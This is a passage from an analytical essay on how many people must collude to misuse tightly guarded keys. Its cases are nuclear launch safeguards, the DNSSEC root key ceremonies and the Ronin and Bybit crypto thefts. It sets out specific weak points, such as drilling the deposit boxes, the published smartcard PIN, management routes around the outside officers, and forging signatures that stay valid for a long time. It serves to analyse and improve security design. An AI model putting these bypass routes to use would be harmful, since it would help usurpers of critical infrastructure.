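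Both statements may be literally true. According to the older manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the equipment that commanded the missiles. That code could have been something other than eight zeros, even though the dials showed zeros. The safeguard would still have been ineffective, because the crew could send the command without getting anything from outside. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 supports Blair on this point, describing that year's change as ending the control centers' independent ability to launch.

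The dispute is about a missile launch code, which Blair called a PAL but the Defense Department does not class as one. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on fitting PALs to Minuteman until a feasibility study was ready. The department's 1996 manual lists PALs as a warhead feature and names a separate "Positive Enable System" for intercontinental missiles. So the zeros do not show that anyone left the PALs on warheads unlocked.

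They do show what happens when the people a code should restrain already have it. Until 1977, the four launch officers could launch without a fifth person despite the lock, though McNamara believed otherwise. He had left the setting of the lock to an organization that saw it as an obstacle, and evidently nobody checked the setting for him.

### Codes released in a crisis

A code must reach the weapon before anyone can legitimately use it, and after that, using the weapon no longer requires the code holder's cooperation. Wiesner presented this to Kennedy as an advantage, because in an emergency officials could release the combination to the American custodian in the field and return to the readiness and control that existed before the locks. But releasing it also brings back the danger of unauthorized use, at the moment when troops are most likely to act on their own. Anderson's chapter describes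 the worry that a local commander under attack might think Washington would let him use the bomb if it knew how bad things were.

Governments can choose when to release codes, but they probably cannot avoid releasing them. In a 2019 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that every state at some point gives up its exclusive ability to use its weapons, whatever its formal rules on authority. Britain does so from the start with its missile submarines. The officers on board keep the arming material in safes, along with a letter of instructions from the prime minister, because an enemy might destroy the government before it could send a code.

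A weapon may stay in American custody even after its code is released. Under the 1996 Department of Defense manual, an allied unit gets its authority to strike through NATO commanders, while the American unit guarding the weapon gets its orders through American commanders. The American unit keeps custody until a valid release order arrives. Once the code is in the field, however, these custodians are the main remaining barrier, as they were before 1962.

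Technicians unlock the PAL on a missile warhead much earlier, before they mount the warhead on the missile, as Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) explain in *Right of Launch*. The PAL protects these warheads in storage and transit, and the launch code is the safeguard once they are on a missile.

Blair and his colleagues worry about what happens to that code after a first, limited nuclear strike. A president can send a selective code that unlocks only particular missiles, but one who is boarding a helicopter and fears losing contact has reason to send the universal code, which lets crews fire everything. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command center could then order further strikes without the president's approval, and launch crews could fire without any order. If the president decided to stop, the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes and someone would have to carry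 them to every base. This often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which need days or weeks to return to port.

If 5% of officers are corruptible, as assumed earlier, the chance that some Minuteman squadron has two corruptible crews on duty during a one-day shift is about one in 1,800. A launch normally takes four willing officers, so the chance rises roughly with the fourth power of that share. If the stress of a nuclear war made 20% of officers willing to launch without authority, the chance would be about one in eight. The 20% is a guess too, and fear might make some officers more careful instead. The scenario also depends on the president sending the universal code, since a selective one would keep the other missiles locked.

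### Thor: two governments and two keys

From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American-built Thor missiles, and a launch required both governments to agree. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the procedure. A Royal Air Force officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The British order came from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command, and the American order from Strategic Air Command through its division in Britain. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the British order originated with the prime minister and the American order with the president.

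Law and politics determined the number of keys. American law required the United States to keep control of the warheads, and the British government had to convince critics at home that it was not handing over the decision. At one stage of the talks, it sought a clause that would "at least appear" to give Britain some physical control over any later missiles on American bases.

At first the planners intended to store the warheads centrally, which would have worked much like a PAL because a British crew acting alone would have had to get a warhead from people somewhere else. But making the missiles ready would have taken 24 to 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only a day's warning of an attack. In May 1960 the government decided to fit the warheads permanently, which cut the time to 15 minutes. According to a memorandum to the American secretary of state, the only real American control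 was now one of the two firing keys.

That control was weaker than it looked. In 1960 a British launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a missile. American technicians then fixed the fault in all the missiles. Britain later learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many missiles together. Another launch officer told the historians that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to expose its weaknesses.

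Twigge and Scott conclude that a British crew might have been able to arm its missile without American consent. The missiles never had PALs, and only one American took part in each launch. His key normally stayed in a safe, although American officers wore their keys around their necks during the Cuban missile crisis. An American launch without British consent was almost inconceivable, because one American could not have overridden a British crew and run the countdown himself. Much of this evidence comes from former officers' letters. Nothing suggests that any crew planned an unauthorized launch.

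Two governments nominally had to approve the weapon's use, but a British crew could have acted alone if it bypassed the keyway or took the key by force. A PAL would have closed this gap by keeping the American approval out of the crew's reach.

The dual key still had a strength that a PAL lacks. Neither the president nor the prime minister could command the other's officer or replace him for refusing, so a leader who wanted to use the missiles illegitimately would have needed the help of someone who did not answer to him.

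Britain got this independence by owning and manning the missiles. In 1983 a member of the House of Lords asked what a similar British veto over American cruise missiles would cost. The government replied with an estimate for providing all 160 missiles itself (Hansard, 1983).

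## The DNSSEC root key: seven people and a one-in-a-million target

Thor's two keyholders served different governments. The organization that runs the root key of the internet's naming system has sought similar independence by having volunteers from outside the organization take part in every use of the key.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a computer. Its designers gave it no strong protection against forged answers, so someone who could tamper with network traffic could send the bank's customers to a different computer. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, adds digital signatures that let software detect forgeries. The operator of each level of the naming system signs a record identifying the keys of the level below, in a chain that starts at the root zone, the file that lists top-level domains such as .com and .jp.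 The first link is the root key, formally the key signing key (KSK). Software that checks signatures already has the public half of this key and trusts it. Anyone who can use the private half can sign false keys and so forge signed answers for any name on the internet, though they would still have to get those answers to the victims, for example by controlling the victims' network connection.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the naming system, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) does the daily work, under the older name IANA. The American company Verisign operates a second key, the zone signing key, which signs the records in the root zone. The root key signs only keys, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains, so PTI needs it just a few times a year.

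### Who must be in the room

PTI keeps copies of the root key in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store a cryptographic key and use it only when someone activates them with the right credentials. PTI uses the HSMs once a quarter in a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded session. At the latest ceremony, on November 12, 2026, PTI approved Verisign's key for the first quarter of 2027, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026).

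IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the operator's public account of its controls, describes three barriers. First, a Ceremony Administrator and an Internal Witness must enter the safe room together. The room has two safes, one for the HSMs and one for deposit boxes. Each safe has two Safe Security Controllers who know its combination, and one of them must be there to open it. Finally, three of seven Crypto Officers must unlock their deposit boxes, each of which contains a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag. Any three cards activate an HSM.

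That makes at least seven people in four roles: a ceremony administrator, a witness, two controllers and three officers. An ordinary signing ceremony needs at least nine, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), because a second witness and a system administrator also attend. The ceremony administrator holds a guard key, and each deposit box opens only with both the guard key and the officer's own key.

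The Crypto Officers come from the internet's technical community and cannot be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each of the two sites has its own seven officers, 14 in all, and IANA flies them in from around the world (The Register, 2020). They are volunteers with no contractual obligation to attend.

Seven more outsiders, the Recovery Key Share Holders, protect the backups of the root key. PTI keeps these encrypted copies in the equipment safes, and any five of the seven shareholders can together rebuild the key that decrypts them. If three shares were lost, the remaining four could not restore a backup, but PTI could issue a new set as long as it still had a working HSM.

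The shareholders keep their shares themselves, typically in a bank deposit box, and PTI rarely sees the shares. A speaker at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) said that staff try to use all the Crypto Officers' cards regularly in ceremonies but cannot do this with the recovery shares, so they ask each holder once a year to confirm that the share is still there.

### Rebuilding the target

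Neither the Air Force nor the designers of permissive action links published a calculation behind their numbers. The Practice Statement gives a target of less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding a group that would collude to pass the barriers, assuming 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. It doesn't show the calculation, but the binomial formula is enough to reproduce it.

At 5%, the chance that at least three of seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is 0.38%, or 1 in 266. The chance that at least one of two safe controllers is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and this applies to each safe. If a people can serve as administrator and w people as witness, the chance that a site has a full set of dishonest keyholders is:

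P = 0.00376 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 × (1 − 0.95ᵃ) × (1 − 0.95ʷ)

The answer depends on a and w, which the Practice Statement does not give. The site with more administrators is less secure, because colluders can recruit any of them.

| People in each of the two roles | Chance at one site | Chance at either site, if the same people serve both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 in a million | 0.68 in a million |
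| 3 | 0.73 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| 4 | 1.2 in a million | 2.5 in a million |

The last column matters because either site can use the root key by itself. A usurper who finds no willing officers in California can try Virginia, which has seven different officers.

The *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010), written for the first ceremonies, contains the original staffing plan. It required two administrators and two witnesses per site, four of each in total, and let one person serve at both sites. The 2022 procedure keeps two of each per site. The minimum in total is two of each, though four are preferred, and there is no maximum. Safe controllers, by contrast, are fixed at two per safe and may not work at both sites.

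With two administrators and two witnesses per site, PTI meets its target at each site. It also meets the target for both sites combined if each person can enter only one. If all four administrators and all four witnesses can enter both, the chance of collusion is 2.5 in a million, which misses the target. These headcounts come from staffing rules, not from a count of current staff. The designers most likely calculated the chance for one site with two people in each role, since that fits both the 2010 plan and the published figure.

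The target also helps explain why three officers are required. With two people in each staff role, a rule of two officers out of seven would give a chance of about four in a million at one site, so three is the smallest number that meets the target. The target does not explain the choice of seven, because three out of nine would also have met it, at 0.76 in a million. The Practice Statement gives no reason for the choice, but the designers may have wanted enough spare officers to cover absences without flying in more people than necessary.

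Recovery is much harder to corrupt. The chance that five of the seven shareholders are dishonest is six in a million, which is above the one-in-a-million target. But they would also need an administrator, a witness and a controller of the equipment safe to get the encrypted backup. If two people are available for each of those posts, the chance of finding all eight dishonest people needed is about 1 in 180 million.

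### A dishonesty rate of 5%

The Practice Statement gives no source for the 5%. It looks like a round number that the designers considered cautious. The nuclear reliability program's yearly removal rate is similar, at roughly 3% to 5%, but nothing connects the two figures.

PTI's screening cannot supply a better estimate. Before someone takes a trusted role, PTI confirms their past employment and education, checks references and, where the law allows, looks at their finances. It repeats the screening at least every five years. These checks may catch a liar or a person in debt, but they reveal little about who would help a government or an employer they believed in.

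The guess matters because seven people must all be dishonest, so the result changes roughly with the seventh power of the rate. For one site with two people in each staff role:

| Share of trusted people who are dishonest | Chance of a full set |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 95 million |
| 5% | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 6% | 1 in 870,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 30,000 |

An error of one percentage point in the rate is enough to miss the target, and doubling the rate makes a dishonest set about 100 times more likely. The target is not a good estimate of the risk to the root key, but it is still useful for comparing designs. For example, it shows that a third officer adds far more security than a smaller pool of witnesses.

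### Four colleagues and three volunteers

Treating the seven as independent causes a larger error. The administrator, the witness and the two safe controllers work for the same organization. Schlyter and his colleagues assigned all these posts to ICANN staff, and under the current Practice Statement PTI still runs the root key with ICANN's staff and facilities. PTI's president, or the team that coordinates security for the root key, chooses the administrator for each ceremony.

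Suppose the four staff members would all do what their management asked, and management has a 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance of a full set at one site is then 0.05 × 0.00376, or about 1 in 5,300, which is more than 500 times the figure for independent staff. If either site will do, it is about 1 in 2,700. In effect, collusion then requires four dishonest people (one superior and three Crypto Officers) instead of seven.

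If the superior is already the usurper, the 5% factor no longer applies and only the officers matter. The chance that at least three of one site's seven officers would help is 1 in 266, and the chance that this is true of at least one site is about 1 in 133.

The staff might not obey. An administrator ordered to open the safes at night would know that something was wrong, and could refuse or tell someone. But the two-person rule in the safe room depends on a witness objecting to what an administrator is doing, and a witness who thinks they are both following a proper instruction has no reason to object.

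That leaves the rule on affiliation as the main protection against ICANN's own management. The three officers who must attend cannot work for ICANN, PTI or Verisign, so nobody at those organizations can order them to bring their keys or fire them from their ordinary jobs for refusing. The rule calls for "organizationally separate parties", which could mean separate only from those three organizations or also from each other. On the first reading, the three officers could share an employer. The rule also doesn't mention governments, so all three could be citizens of one country and have reason to fear the same security service.

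PTI also helps choose the outsiders. Its security team maintains the list of Crypto Officers, organizes handovers and runs the background checks. A usurper at the top of the organization could try to fill vacancies with friends over time. He would need three of the seven places at one site, and the officers serve limited terms.

### Opening the boxes without the officers

The officers take home only the keys to their deposit boxes, and their smartcards stay in the safe room. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each facility to contain everything needed to activate an HSM. A permissive action link does the reverse, keeping the code away from the people who have the weapon. At the root key's sites, the device and the credentials that activate it are a few steps apart, and someone without the keys can drill the boxes open.

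The cards have a PIN, but it doesn't increase the number of people who would have to collude. The policy sets it to 11223344 on every smartcard, and IANA publishes the policy on its website, so anyone who gets three cards can use them. Nobody believes this PIN is secret, unlike the eight zeros on the Minuteman panel.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) gives PTI's staff instructions for getting them when the Crypto Officers are unavailable and the current signatures are about to expire. The staff first tell the officers that a ceremony is needed and look for a later date. If there is not enough time, they film the event, prepare signed statements about it, and drill any deposit boxes they cannot open with keys. If circumstances allow, they may instead ask the officers to send their keys by courier in sealed packaging. Then they sign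 as usual. The procedure does not require any outsider to approve or attend.

This route is justified because the root zone's keys need regular new signatures, each valid for at most 21 days. PTI signs a quarter's worth in advance, at a ceremony held at least 33 days before the quarter begins. If it failed to produce the next set in time, software that checks signatures would reject genuine answers, and its users would lose access to websites and email. Without an emergency route, five of a site's seven officers could block signing there by not attending. If each officer independently had a 5% chance of being absent, the chance of five or more being absent would be only about six in a million, but officers might all be absent for the same reason.

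Letting staff drill the boxes solves the problem of absent officers, but it also removes the outsiders' veto. The procedure does not distinguish between officers who are ill and officers who refuse to come. If all seven told PTI that they would not come because a proposed signature was illegitimate, management could treat them as unavailable and go ahead.

Drilling is not a recent addition. The 2010 guide already described how to drill the box of a lost officer, with the replacement officer present to check its contents, and how to drill a safe when nobody had the combination. The 2022 procedure likewise lets an administrator force a safe open in front of a witness. Each step lowers the number of people who are physically necessary:

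| Route to the root key | People a usurper needs | Chance that they are available at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Normal barriers | 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| Drill the deposit boxes | 4 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Drill the boxes and force both safes | 2 | 1 in 105 |
| One superior whom the staff obey | 1 | 1 in 20 |

The chances again assume 5% dishonesty and two people in each staff role. They measure how easily someone could reach the key but don't account for detection. Two people using a drill would make a lot of noise, and the building has many sensors.

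The superior in the last row can make the drilling official. In a declared disaster, the Practice Statement allows departures from the normal controls if the operator's management consents and documents them. Representatives of PTI and ICANN make up the committee that approves departures from the key management policy. The committee can also amend the Practice Statement, and an amendment takes effect as soon as it is published if the committee decides it is urgently needed to prevent a security breach. Crypto Officers don't vote on any of these decisions. One organization therefore controls both the emergency route and changes to the rules, so the effective count is one.

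An attacker could also bypass PTI by gaining control of Verisign's zone signing key, which signs the records in the root zone. PTI has already used the root key to sign Verisign's key for the coming quarter, so the attacker could forge records until those signatures expired or someone noticed. The number of people this would take depends on Verisign's controls. The Practice Statement bars anyone from having a role in guarding both keys, so one person can't count towards compromising both, but a forger needs only one key. The root key alone is enough because whoever controls it can create and sign a new zone signing key.

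### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In 2020 both kinds of disruption happened within three months. In February, after the Crypto Officers had traveled to El Segundo, California, for a ceremony, staff preparing for it found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. PTI had to bring in locksmiths to force the safe open, and the ceremony took place four days late. The Crypto Officers did not have to approve the repair. But forcing the safe was slow and conspicuous, which makes the two-person route in the table less attractive to anyone who hopes to go unnoticed.

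Then the pandemic stopped the officers from traveling. On April 7 PTI's committee revised the disaster procedure and added a scenario for a long period without the necessary people or buildings. Later that month a small group of staff held the next ceremony at El Segundo. Crypto Officers had sent their deposit-box keys ahead in tamper-evident bags. Staff used them to open the boxes while the officers watched by video.

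The officers kept some control, since each had decided whether to send a key and could watch what the staff did with it. But an officer who saw something wrong on a screen could not take the card back. Once the keys arrived, ICANN's employees had the HSMs, the cards, the guard key and the officers' keys in one building. The officers had given their approval in advance, much as a president does by releasing a PAL code early, and then depended on the staff to use it as agreed.

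The staff also signed for three quarters instead of one, so that they could skip the next two ceremonies. PTI held the later signatures and passed them to Verisign when they were due. This was a sensible way to reduce the need for emergency access, but it meant that the staff had used the root key to sign Verisign's keys about nine months ahead, and nobody could reconsider at the usual quarterly meeting. The Practice Statement now requires executives from both organizations to approve such an extension.

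Nothing suggests that anyone misused the root key during the pandemic, and the alternative might have been to let the signatures expire. But the episode shows that the independence assumption can fail for absence as well as dishonesty. A formula that assumed each officer had an independent 5% chance of being away would have put the chance of all seven being away at less than one in a billion.

PTI continues to practice for emergencies. In an exercise described in its *Contingency and Continuity of Operations Plan Test Report* (2025), staff had to plan and hold signing ceremonies under severe time pressure. Verisign employees took part and helped expose mistaken assumptions about how recovery would work.

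### Preventing misuse and detecting it

Staff can reach the key without the Crypto Officers, so the officers cannot prevent a determined management from misusing it. But they can find out about the misuse and tell other people. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* lists among their duties witnessing the ceremony and attesting to the wider community that the staff conducted it properly.

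IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) relies on detection as well as prevention, and describes "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the private key as completely unacceptable. The access system logs every entry and sends copies to an outside monitoring company. The company must respond as if there were an intrusion if it loses contact with the sensors or if someone enters without the access manager's advance authorization. Building guards then remove the intruder or call the police. Even the metal keys that open the doors when the electronic system fails must always set off an alarm, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025).

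These measures work well against a thief, or against an administrator and a witness acting on their own, but less well against the superiors of those two. The PTI and ICANN committee elects the access manager, who decides which entries count as authorized. The monitoring company reports alarms to that manager or to PTI's security team, and it has no reason to raise an alarm if the manager has approved a visit. The system administrators, who are not among the seven, hold the codes that program the access and alarm systems.

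If someone drilled into a Crypto Officer's box, the officer would find a damaged or different lock, or a bag with the wrong serial number. The officer, an outsider, would be the first independent person to see this evidence. But a dishonest administrator might not need to drill. The administrator gives each new officer the keys to a box and also holds the guard key, so an administrator who had copied the officers' keys beforehand could open the boxes without damage. The sealed bags would then be the main remaining evidence of tampering.

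Each site's officers see their boxes only about every six months, because ceremonies are quarterly and alternate between two sites. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) took place in El Segundo in August, with the next one in Culpeper, Virginia, in November. Some officers see their boxes less often, because only three have to attend. The security policy recommends keeping video from between ceremonies for at least six months. If someone broke in just after a ceremony, the recording could be close to deletion by the time an officer noticed anything.

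An intruder would need only one visit. PTI's 21-day limit on signatures is a rule for its staff, and the HSM would not enforce it if the intruder supplied different signing software. He could sign his own zone signing key with a signature valid for years, put everything back and never return. He might then use his forgeries against only a few chosen people. Wide use would probably attract attention quickly, because many researchers and network operators watch the root zone.

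After discovering the theft, PTI would have to replace the root key. The Practice Statement commits it to publishing an interim key within 48 hours. But every computer that checks signatures must learn to trust the new key, and any that hasn't will stop working properly when the old key is removed. When PTI loses a key, it gives operators at least 30 days' notice before relying on the replacement. Waiting that long after a theft would give the thief more time, so PTI would have to choose between breaking some networks and leaving others exposed.

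An ordinary replacement is much slower. PTI added the current root key to the root zone in January 2025 and began signing with it 21 months later, on October 11, 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The change went as planned, although ICANN received reports of effects on some systems. The old key will be revoked on January 11, 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry operator.

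The need for everyone to accept a new key does protect against abuse of the emergency procedure. If both sites are unusable, staff may create a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere, again without any outsider. A usurper could follow the same steps, but the key would be useless until the people who run and supply DNS software chose to trust it. They do not work for ICANN, and they would surely ask why PTI had abandoned its facilities. These thousands of independent people have no such say over the existing key, because their machines already trust it.

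### Both sites in one country

Both key facilities, PTI's offices and Verisign are in the United States. The affiliation rule was meant to keep the Crypto Officers independent of three organizations, which do not include the American government. The government could order PTI's staff to open the safes, or seize a site and everything in it. Officers in other countries could refuse to travel, but the government would already have their cards. They could still warn the public if they heard of the seizure, unless the government acted secretly and put everything back.

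Moving one of the sites abroad would not solve this problem, because each site can use the root key without the other. A facility in Switzerland, for example, would give the Swiss government the same opportunity without taking it away from the American one. A foreign site would mainly protect against losing access, since no single government could close both sites. If PTI wanted misuse to require two governments, as the Thor agreement tried to do, it would have to divide the key so that neither site could sign alone. An earthquake, a court order or a jammed safe at either site could then stop the signing, and PTI would need a new way to sign in an emergency.

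## The Ronin bridge: five of nine keys within reach of one company

Unlike the root key, the Ronin bridge is known to have been robbed. In March 2022 thieves took almost $620 million from it by using five valid signatures to satisfy its 5-of-9 approval rule.

The company Sky Mavis developed Ronin, a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), for its game Axie Infinity. Players used the Ronin bridge to move assets between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, according to the cryptocurrency news site Forkast. The bridge held the ether, Ethereum's currency, that backed players' tokens on Ronin. Nine computers called validators confirmed deposits and withdrawals, and the bridge paid out a withdrawal once five had signed it. No person had to review withdrawals, so the keyholders were in effect the organizations that ran the validators.

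### Four keys and a borrowed signature

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice of the theft, the company had set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the blockchain or got stuck while catching up. A higher threshold would have delayed withdrawals whenever that happened. With only four validators, the company could not approve a withdrawal alone.

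A fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, an organization whose members vote on decisions such as how to use its treasury. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO to help it distribute free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but the company's Ronin post-mortem, *Back to Building*, acknowledges that nobody revoked the permission.

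The thieves deceived one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to get into the company's systems. There they gained control of its four validators, and the leftover permission gave them the DAO's signature. On March 23 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar, in two transactions. About a third of the ether belonged to the DAO's treasury. Three weeks later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, as UPI (2022) reported. The U.S. Treasury named the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

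Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the theft on March 29, six days after it happened, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

The thieves were outsiders who stole access, and nobody at Sky Mavis or the DAO agreed to help them, so the theft doesn't show how many keyholders would join a plot. But an executive or administrator who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could have used the same five keys without deceiving anyone. An executive might need help from employees, who could refuse, but a validator signs for whoever controls it.

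### Counting organizations instead of keys

Keyholders whom the same organization can direct count as one group. The number of organizations a usurper must win over is the number of groups it takes to reach m keys, counting from the largest group down.

Sky Mavis officially held four of Ronin's nine keys, more than any other organization. A key from any other organization would bring the total to the required five, so at least two organizations had to cooperate. Once Sky Mavis could also sign for the DAO, it controlled five keys and could meet the threshold alone.

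Starting with the largest group gives the right answer because no other choice of the same number of groups holds more keys. A rule therefore requires at least d organizations only if the d − 1 largest groups together hold fewer than m keys. The table applies this test to several ways of distributing nine keys.

| Who can direct the nine keys | Rule | Organizations to win over |
|---|---|---|
| One organization has 4, five have 1 each | 5 of 9 | 2 |
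| One organization has 5, four have 1 each | 5 of 9 | 1 |
| Three organizations have 3 each | 5 of 9 | 2 |
| One organization has 3, six have 1 each | 5 of 9 | 3 |
| Nine organizations have 1 each | 5 of 9 | 5 |

Sky Mavis held four keys, one short of the five required, so a single lent signature was enough for it to reach the threshold. If a rule requires m signatures, it can withstand one lent signature only if no group holds more than m − 2 keys, or three in this case.

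To find the problem, an auditor would have needed a list of everyone who could make each key sign, including anyone with temporary permission. A list of the validators' owners would not have revealed it, because the DAO still owned its validator.

A keyholder may also answer to both an employer and a government. The number of employers a usurper must win over may then differ from the number of governments, and security depends on the lower number. If the usurper could combine an employer with a government, adding the sizes of the two groups would count anyone who belongs to both twice, so the designer has to check each combination individually.

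### The Nakamoto coefficient

People in the blockchain field call this kind of count the "Nakamoto coefficient", a measure that Srinivasan and Lee proposed in *Quantifying Decentralization* and named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. It is the smallest number of entities that together control 51% of a subsystem's capacity, such as the computing power that Bitcoin's miners use to add records to its ledger. A "modified" coefficient uses a different percentage when an attacker needs more or less than 51%. For Ronin's validators, the threshold was five ninths, and the coefficient calculated from the public list was two.

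Srinivasan and Lee also considered the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, but it does not give the number of parties an attacker needs. In their example of a system with 1,000 exchanges and 10 miners, the exchanges are the more unequal group, yet an attacker might need 57 exchanges to compromise that group and only three miners to compromise the other.

A blockchain depends on several subsystems, including its miners, its software and the developers who write it. Srinivasan and Lee assume that an attacker who controls any essential subsystem can compromise the whole, so they take the lowest coefficient among them. The effective count is a minimum over all routes for the same reason. In their data from July 2017, the lowest coefficient was one for both Bitcoin and Ethereum, because most of the computers on each network ran the same program.

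They concede that the result depends on which subsystems an analyst calls essential. The number will be higher if the analyst thinks a single dominant program is harmless, and it will be one, whatever the miners do, if the analyst counts Ethereum's founder as a subsystem. An effective count has the same weakness, since it will be too high if the analyst overlooks a route. For example, anyone who calculated Ronin's coefficient in early 2022 without knowing about the DAO's permission would have got two.

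### What Ronin changed

On the day it discovered the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. If the other five validators belonged to separate organizations, a thief now needed keys from Sky Mavis and four of those organizations, or three of them if Sky Mavis could still sign for the DAO. Two days later, the company replaced all its old validators.

An 8-of-9 rule stalls withdrawals whenever two validators are unavailable, and Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five to avoid this problem. If each validator were unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, withdrawals would stall about 7% of the time, compared with 0.003% under the old 5-of-9 rule. Sky Mavis could also have blocked every withdrawal by itself. Neither problem mattered at first, because the company had closed the bridge.

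The concentration of keys seems to explain the theft better than Ronin's own explanation, which was that it had too few validators. If nine organizations had each held one key, the thieves would have had to break into five of them under the original rule. Ronin increased the number of validators to 11, set a target of 21 within three months and hoped eventually to have more than 100. More validators help only if other organizations run them. A company that ran 15 of 21 could meet a 70% threshold alone.

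The bridge reopened in June 2022 with thresholds that depended on the size of the withdrawal, as Ronin announced:

| Withdrawal | Signatures required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 70% of validators | Daily limit |
| $1 million to under $10 million | 90% of validators | Daily limit |
| $10 million or more | 90% of validators | Human review, seven-day review period |

Setting the threshold as a percentage has an advantage over using a fixed number, because m rises as the organization adds keyholders. The seven-day review would also have given Sky Mavis time to notice the 2022 theft before the money left.

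The new design still left ways around its safeguards. An administrator could reset the $50 million daily limit. A separate group of "governors" could vote to add or remove validators, change the thresholds or replace the bridge's software. Anyone who won over enough governors to carry a vote would not need the existing validators.

In August 2024 an upgrade that had gone through this governance process accidentally disabled the threshold. According to the security firm Three Sigma, it left the minimum vote weight at zero, so any signature was enough. Outsiders who found the mistake took about $12 million of the more than $850 million in the bridge, and later returned what they took. Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* reports that a cap on each withdrawal limited the loss. The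 cap worked even though withdrawals no longer required any collusion.

Ronin has since retired the old bridge and moved its assets, worth more than $450 million, to a system from Chainlink, according to The Defiant's *Ronin Network Migrates $450M Legacy Bridge Across 12 Assets to Chainlink CCIP*. In May 2026 Ronin stopped being an independent blockchain and began relying on Ethereum for its security. It told its governing validators that they would need to vote to give up their roles.

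### Colleagues who might refuse

The grouping rule assumes that every member of a group will obey whoever directs it. This is reasonable for validators, but people, such as the staff who open the root key's safes, might refuse an improper request. A more realistic model would give each person some probability of obeying.

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that defeats several safeguards together. Here the common cause is a corrupt superior. Let c be the chance that the superior is corrupt, and p the chance that a keyholder would help a usurper without any pressure from above. Let f be the chance that a keyholder who would not otherwise help follows a corrupt superior's request. With a corrupt superior, each keyholder then approves with probability

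r = p + (1 − p) · f

Write T(x) for the chance that at least m of n keyholders approve if each does so independently with probability x, which is the binomial sum used earlier. The overall chance that a usurper can get a quorum is

P = c · T(r) + (1 − c) · T(p)

All five keyholders in a 3-of-5 rule might have the same superior. If c and p are both 5% and f is 50%, each keyholder has a 52.5% chance of approving when the superior is corrupt, and the chance that at least three approve is 54.7%. The overall chance is 0.05 × 0.547 + 0.95 × 0.00116, or about 2.8%, which is 25 times the figure for independent keyholders.

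| Chance that a keyholder follows a corrupt superior | 3-of-5 rule | 5-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.0004% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 0.20% |
| 100% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Requiring all five approvals instead of three makes misuse about 3,700 times less likely when the keyholders are independent. If half of them would follow a corrupt superior, the same change makes misuse only 14 times less likely. If all of them would, the change makes almost no difference to the likelihood of misuse.

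Replacing some of the keyholders can reduce the chance of misuse nearly as much as raising the threshold. If only two of the five answer to the superior and the other three are independent outsiders, the chance of misuse under the 3-of-5 rule falls from 2.8% to 0.32%, with f still at 50%. This arrangement also passes the grouping test, because the superior directs fewer than three keys. Unlike a 5-of-5 rule, it doesn't give every keyholder a veto.

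The value of f is a guess, and like p it would vary with the request. A superior who can dismiss people for refusing and appoint replacements can push f towards 100%.

### Bybit: three signers and one display

Keyholders who answer to different superiors can still make the same mistake if they get their information from the same source. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required three signatures to move funds out of a long-term storage wallet. On February 21, 2025, its signers approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually gave thieves control of the wallet, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

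The signers used a web application from an outside supplier, Safe. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and used it to change what the application displayed to Bybit. Bybit's chief executive said in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* that all the signers saw the same falsified screen with the correct address on it. Bybit (2025) announced that outside investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

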